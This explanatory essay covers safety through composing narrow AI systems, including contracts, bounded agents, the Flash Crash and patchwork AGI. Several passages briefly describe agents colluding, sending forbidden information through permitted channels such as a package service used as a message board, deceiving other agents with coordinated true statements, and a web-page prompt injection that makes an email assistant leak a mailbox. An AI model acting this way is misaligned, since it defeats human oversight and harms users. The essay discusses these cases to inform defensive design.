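The engineer Eric Drexler has twice proposed combining narrow systems as a way to use very advanced AI safely. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) assumes a hard case in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands how they work internally, people will use them anyway, and nobody has fully solved how to control them. His plan separates a system's knowledge from its ability to learn.

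1. An AI system rewrites itself as the smallest program that can still learn well. (MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of size.) Facts take up space and can be taught later, so the smallest learner should contain very few of them, much as a baby can learn any language but knows no words.
2. Developers copy this learner and teach each copy only what its specialty requires, keeping a record of what they teach. A copy that designs aircraft needs aerodynamics but not politics.
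3. They can then shrink each specialist again, so that it keeps only what its job needs and perhaps can no longer learn.
4. Each specialist starts every task from the same saved state, so it carries nothing over from earlier tasks.
5. Developers join the specialists through fixed channels that carry only one kind of material, such as equations or engineering specifications.

In Drexler's example, an engineer describes a part to a program that can chat and read sketches. A second program turns the conversation into a formal physical specification. Other specialized programs generate designs, test them in simulation and store the best ones in a catalogue. The programs that produce designs never talk to the engineer, so they have little opportunity to manipulate anyone.

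Step 1 remains hypothetical, because today's most capable models acquired their abilities and knowledge together, from the same body of text. In step 2, developers control what they teach a specialist but not what it infers on its own, which Drexler accepts can be extremely hard to judge. He also says the techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because someone could build a dangerous system out of safe specialists.

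*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes comprehensive AI services and is less concerned with what a system knows.

1. People value AI for the services it performs, such as translating a document or designing a bridge.
2. Developing a new service consists of tasks too, including design, training and testing, and AI services can increasingly do these.
3. A collection of services that can develop new services can expand to cover any task people want done.
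4. The collection as a whole is therefore general, although it need not contain a single agent with broad goals of its own.

Under this proposal, a translation service may know a great deal about the world, which improves its translations, as long as its only task is to translate. This suits large language models much better than the 2015 plan does. However, it gives up the most dependable kind of limit, a lack of ability, and relies on controlling what people and programs can ask each service to do. Drexler warns that services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and says further study is needed of the conditions that would prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in the collection of services.

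### Bounded agents and their interfaces

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, give a more practical reason for dividing up a system. Many harms require several abilities at once, so a designer can separate those abilities and guard the connections between them.

One example is an assistant that reads private e-mail, browses any web page and sends messages. Text hidden in a web page could instruct it to send someone the contents of the mailbox. The designer could divide the job among three agents. One reads the mail and writes summaries, another browses in a sandbox, and the third sends only what a separate checker has approved. The attack would then have to pass through a connection between agents, where software can log, filter or block it.

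Designers should judge each component together with its interface, meaning the information it exchanges and the actions it may trigger. Hyland and colleagues consider a narrow checking program unsafe if it can communicate without restriction, whereas a powerful planner may be acceptable if it cannot carry out its plans. Certifying the components alone would wrongly approve the checking program and reject the planner.

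They also list ways the design can fail. The division of labour may leave out a necessary step, agents may collude, or the system may reassemble a dangerous set of abilities by delegating tasks. An agent may also pass forbidden information through a permitted channel, much as OpenAI's agents used a package service as a message board.

Hyland and colleagues argue for their design but give no measurements. They say researchers still need benchmarks that compare bounded systems with single models on the same tasks and budget.

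### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers can join parts using assume-guarantee contracts, which specify how each part will behave if its inputs and surroundings meet stated conditions. A contract for a robot's brake might guarantee that the robot will stop within half a metre if the floor is dry and the robot is moving at no more than one metre a second.

To connect two parts, engineers check that what the first guarantees satisfies what the second assumes. If the brake assumes a maximum speed, the motor controller has to guarantee one. They must also show that all the guarantees together produce the behaviour they want from the whole system. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this an explicit condition: local promises certify safety only if together they entail the global safety goal. If P₁ to Pₙ are the promises and G is the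 goal, engineers have to prove:

P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₙ together imply G

This is often the hard part, because each promise can be true while G is false.

Guarantees that depend on one another need extra care. Two robots that share a corridor might each be guaranteed to move slowly as long as the other does. If both start at full speed, neither guarantee is violated. Engineers therefore have to prove that both robots start slowly and that every later step keeps them slow.

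*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies contracts to a care robot directed by a language model. A caregiver tells the robot to visit three rooms before 3 p.m., check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone resting. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intentions and the home's rules before the robot observes its surroundings. The second uses the sensors to decide whether conditions are within the operational design domain, and blocks one room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls speed and force while the robot moves, and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

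Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could replace all three, because the necessary information arrives at different times. The first layer's check cannot account for someone who steps into the corridor later. The argument is persuasive, but the architecture is a sketch for one agent, and they leave groups of agents to later work. If the maker replaces the language model, the contracts still apply, but the maker must remeasure how often each layer meets its guarantee.

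*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) addresses a smaller problem with working software that turns rules about an agent's use of tools into a simple automatic checker. Across four benchmarks, the checker was competitive with checks by language models and much faster. This paper, too, leaves contracts between agents to future research.

### A household robot with three modules

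Suppose a company builds a household robot from three modules that have each passed their own safety review.

| Module | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | Hands over each prescribed tablet at the right time and dose | The physician's list includes everything the resident takes |
| Payment | Buys only from approved shops, only after the resident confirms, and spends at most $50 a week | The resident is entitled to spend the money |
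| Movement | Carries objects without dropping them or hitting anyone | Each object weighs under two kilograms and is neither hot nor sharp |

The resident takes the blood thinner apixaban. Her knee hurts, so she asks the robot for ibuprofen. The payment module finds a packet for $9 at an approved shop, she confirms the purchase, and the movement module carries the delivery to her chair. At six o'clock the medication module hands over the correct dose of apixaban. She takes both medicines for a week, which raises her risk of serious bleeding.

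All three modules met their guarantees, but the medication module relied on a false assumption that no other module guaranteed. Even repeated testing of each module alone would not have revealed the problem.

A contract could close this gap by requiring the payment module to get the medication module's approval before buying any medicine. A neighbour could still bring ibuprofen, so the robot would also have to ask the resident what else she takes. If the medication module refuses the purchase, the robot needs another way to help with her pain, such as calling a pharmacist. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how developers validate AI agents, identifies the specification of such stops and handoffs as a recurring gap. It also warns that a digital attack can create a physical hazard. For example, a false instruction on a shop's web page could lead this robot to bring the resident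 the wrong medicine.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that systems that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The proof uses a case in which one system has ability A, another has ability B, and a forbidden result requires both. The two systems can reach that result together, though neither can alone. Spera acknowledges that the proof is almost trivial, but it is useful because it shows that better testing of either system cannot remove the problem.

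Spera also examined 900 recorded sequences in which AI agents used tools, and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several abilities at once. This figure doesn't measure how often the combinations were dangerous. Spera recommends listing the smallest dangerous combinations in advance and checking each new assembly against the list. He works for a company with a provisional patent on this method. Even ten modules can form 120 groups of three, and the list can only include combinations whose effects somebody knows. Pharmacologists have such lists for medicines, but nobody has one for everything that can go wrong in a home.

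Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a more pessimistic result. They consider an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. The agent is safe only if the first program never finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given program will finish. A method exists when memory and running time are limited, but it can take impractically long. They also conclude that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group.

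These results rule out a method of checking that works for every possible agent, but a designer can choose an agent that is easy to check. A robot that can call only 12 fixed functions and can't write programs is much easier to analyse than one with a general-purpose computer. The theorem is therefore a good argument for restricting an agent's tools, but a weaker argument against combining parts that already have few tools.

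### Ten parts that each work 99% of the time

Suppose a task needs ten parts and each works 99% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten work is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

Nearly one task in ten would go wrong, or about three a day for a robot that does 30 such tasks.

Even if the parts don't fail independently, the chance that all ten work is between 90% and 99%. It is 1 − 10 × 0.01, or 90%, if no two parts ever fail on the same task, and 99% if all ten always fail together. Bensalem and colleagues use a lower bound of this kind because layers that rely on the same language model are unlikely to fail independently.

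Independence matters much more when one part checks another. If a planner makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of tasks and a checker misses 1% of those mistakes, a dangerous mistake goes undetected in one task in 10,000. But if both run on the same model and have the same blind spot, the checker might miss all the planner's mistakes, and the rate would be one in 100.

Each part also has to remain 99% reliable inside the assembly, where its inputs come from other parts and include their mistakes. Even then, 90.4% is only the chance that every part works, and in the ibuprofen example the resident was at risk even though every part worked.

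Testing the parts separately does not make up for this. If developers test each of the ten parts 300 times without a failure, they can use the reasoning behind the rule of three to bound the sum of the ten failure rates at about 1%. Testing the whole robot 300 times without a failure would give the same bound on its failure rate, and testing the parts together might also expose a dangerous interaction.

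### The Flash Crash

The best-documented harm from interacting automated systems is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their findings that September.

At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target selling rate was 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes.

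The selling program made this worse because its formula tied its sales to trading volume, which rose when high-frequency traders resold contracts to one another, even without any new long-term buyers. If volume goes from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, a program that sells 9% of volume speeds up from 1,800 contracts a minute to 3,600, just when the market is least able to absorb the sales.

The disruption spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier, including some at a penny and others at $100,000. The main indices recovered to close about 3% down.

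In the 2010 flash crash, some trading programs sold a fixed share of the volume and others bought from one trader to sell to another, both of which are narrow, ordinary jobs. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems stopped the fall in the futures price by automatically pausing trading for five seconds. The pause acted where all the orders met, which supports the view that designers have to control interfaces as well as components.

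The episode is still an imperfect test of combining narrow systems, because competing firms owned the programs and nobody had designed them to work together. The market was also under stress that day, and American prosecutors later charged a British trader whose deceptive orders, they said, had contributed to the episode. A company that builds every module of its robot could require contracts between the modules, which no single trading firm could do for programs it didn't own.

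### Groups of language-model agents

Experiments with language models provide more controlled evidence. Researchers usually give each agent a role, such as planner or checker, and let the agents exchange messages. Bensalem and colleagues cite a 2025 catalogue, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, of 14 ways such groups fail. The failures come from the system's design, misalignment between the agents, or poor checking of results. Better individual agents would not necessarily fix the first two kinds.

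They also cite a 2026 experiment, *Lying with Truths*, in which agents steered others towards false beliefs by coordinating true pieces of information. A filter that looked for false statements would pass every such message. As in the ibuprofen example, acceptable pieces combine into something unacceptable.

Whether a group of agents does better than a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of group under similar budgets. A group with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parallel parts. Every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. Messages between agents use up part of the budget and can lose information that the next step needs.

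The agents that attacked Hugging Face also did more together than any could have done alone. The attack shows that a group can gain abilities without anyone designing it to, but it isn't evidence that narrow agents would do the same, because these agents were already broadly capable.

### Generalist and specialist robots

A generalist robot model is trained on many tasks, often across several kinds of robot, while a specialist is trained for one task or one robot. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. Where a laboratory had little data, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the laboratory's own method. Where there was plenty of data for one robot, a small generalist did no better than a model trained on that robot alone, but a much larger generalist outperformed the single-robot model.

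*OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch et al., 2024) adapted a generalist robot model to new tasks and compared it with a specialist method trained from scratch. The specialist did as well or better on narrow tasks with a single instruction, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, but the generalist did better on tasks with several objects and varied instructions.

The Toyota Research Institute ran a more careful comparison in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), in which the people running the real-world trials did not know which model they were testing. Generalist models given further training on a particular task usually beat models trained on that task alone, and could learn a new task with a third to a fifth as much data. Without the further training, the generalists' results were more mixed.

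These results support training broadly first and specializing afterwards, which fits the suggestion that some narrow skills need broad training data. They don't show that one model should control everything a home robot does, because the experiments compared task success rather than injuries, and tested a generalist against individual specialists but not against a combination of them.

A single model that turns camera images directly into a robot's movements avoids the errors that occur when one module passes its output to another. But a safety check then has no message to inspect between finding the medicine and picking it up. The designer can still limit the arm's force from outside the model, though this will not stop the robot from picking up the wrong bottle.

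Hyland and colleagues suggest using a general model to discover how to do a task, then training a bounded component to carry it out. The component would be easier to test and would need fewer permissions. This seems reasonable for a repeated chore like loading a dishwasher. It helps less in unfamiliar situations, where the robot would have to use the general model again.

### Generality in the whole

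If designers succeed in combining narrow systems, the result might be as general as the single model they wanted to avoid. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is general. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), they call this possibility "patchwork AGI".

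Tomašev and colleagues give the example of several agents producing a financial report. One agent assigns the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. The first then combines the results into a report that no agent could have produced alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because a specialist is often cheaper than the best general model, and because shared communication standards make agents easier to connect. A network could become general gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better way of assigning tasks. AGI could therefore emerge without anyone deciding to build it, and possibly without anyone noticing.

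Drexler replies that a collection of services is not equivalent to one agent pursuing one goal. A city can supply almost any service without an overall plan. On this view, generality is not dangerous by itself. He also argues that collusion among systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. Hyland and colleagues would add that designers can keep apart the abilities a particular harm requires, even if the whole system is broad.

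Both replies depend on somebody controlling the connections. The maker of a household robot can control them, but in an open market, where any agent can hire any other, nobody decides the overall combination. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose markets cut off from the open internet and real financial systems, with approved gateways for information and human checks before an agent's output affects the outside world. They also suggest that higher-risk sectors may require agents to go through a closed sandbox first, which would amount to staged deployment for groups of agents.

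At a stage gate, developers would have to test the group of agents as well as its members. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups can do but their members cannot. A developer could require a new review whenever a group gained such an ability, but detecting it would depend on testing the right combination of agents.

### Moral principles in a new domain

A combined robot also needs principles for all its jobs. The Andersons' medicine robot challenges a refusal if accepting it would allow any preventable harm. If the designers applied the same principle to movement, the robot would challenge a resident every time she got up to walk to the kitchen without her frame, because a fall would be a preventable harm. Most people would find that intolerable.

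The principle also works badly for financial decisions. If she wants to give $500 to a nephew, no one has a physician's authority to rate the harm, and there is no obvious overseer to notify. A physician has a duty of confidentiality, but a message about her spending might go to a son who hopes to inherit.

The Andersons' method may transfer better than the principle it produced. Designers could choose the duties that matter for payments, collect cases on which people agree, and learn a new rule from them. They would need duties that the medicine cases never tested, such as fairness to people outside the home.

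Li and colleagues found that emergent misalignment is usually worst close to the training data. If good conduct spreads in the same way, a principle learned from medicine would have less effect as the robot's tasks became less like medicine. This is only a conjecture, and the evidence for it is indirect, because the experiments trained models to behave badly.

Learning a separate principle for each module would leave conflicts between the principles. If a refill costs $80 and the weekly limit is $50, the medication principle favours buying it and the payment principle forbids it. Cases from either domain alone don't show which principle should take priority, so the designers would have to collect judgements about cases where the two conflict. The robot could ask a person instead, but only if the payment module sends the medication module the reason it blocked the purchase.
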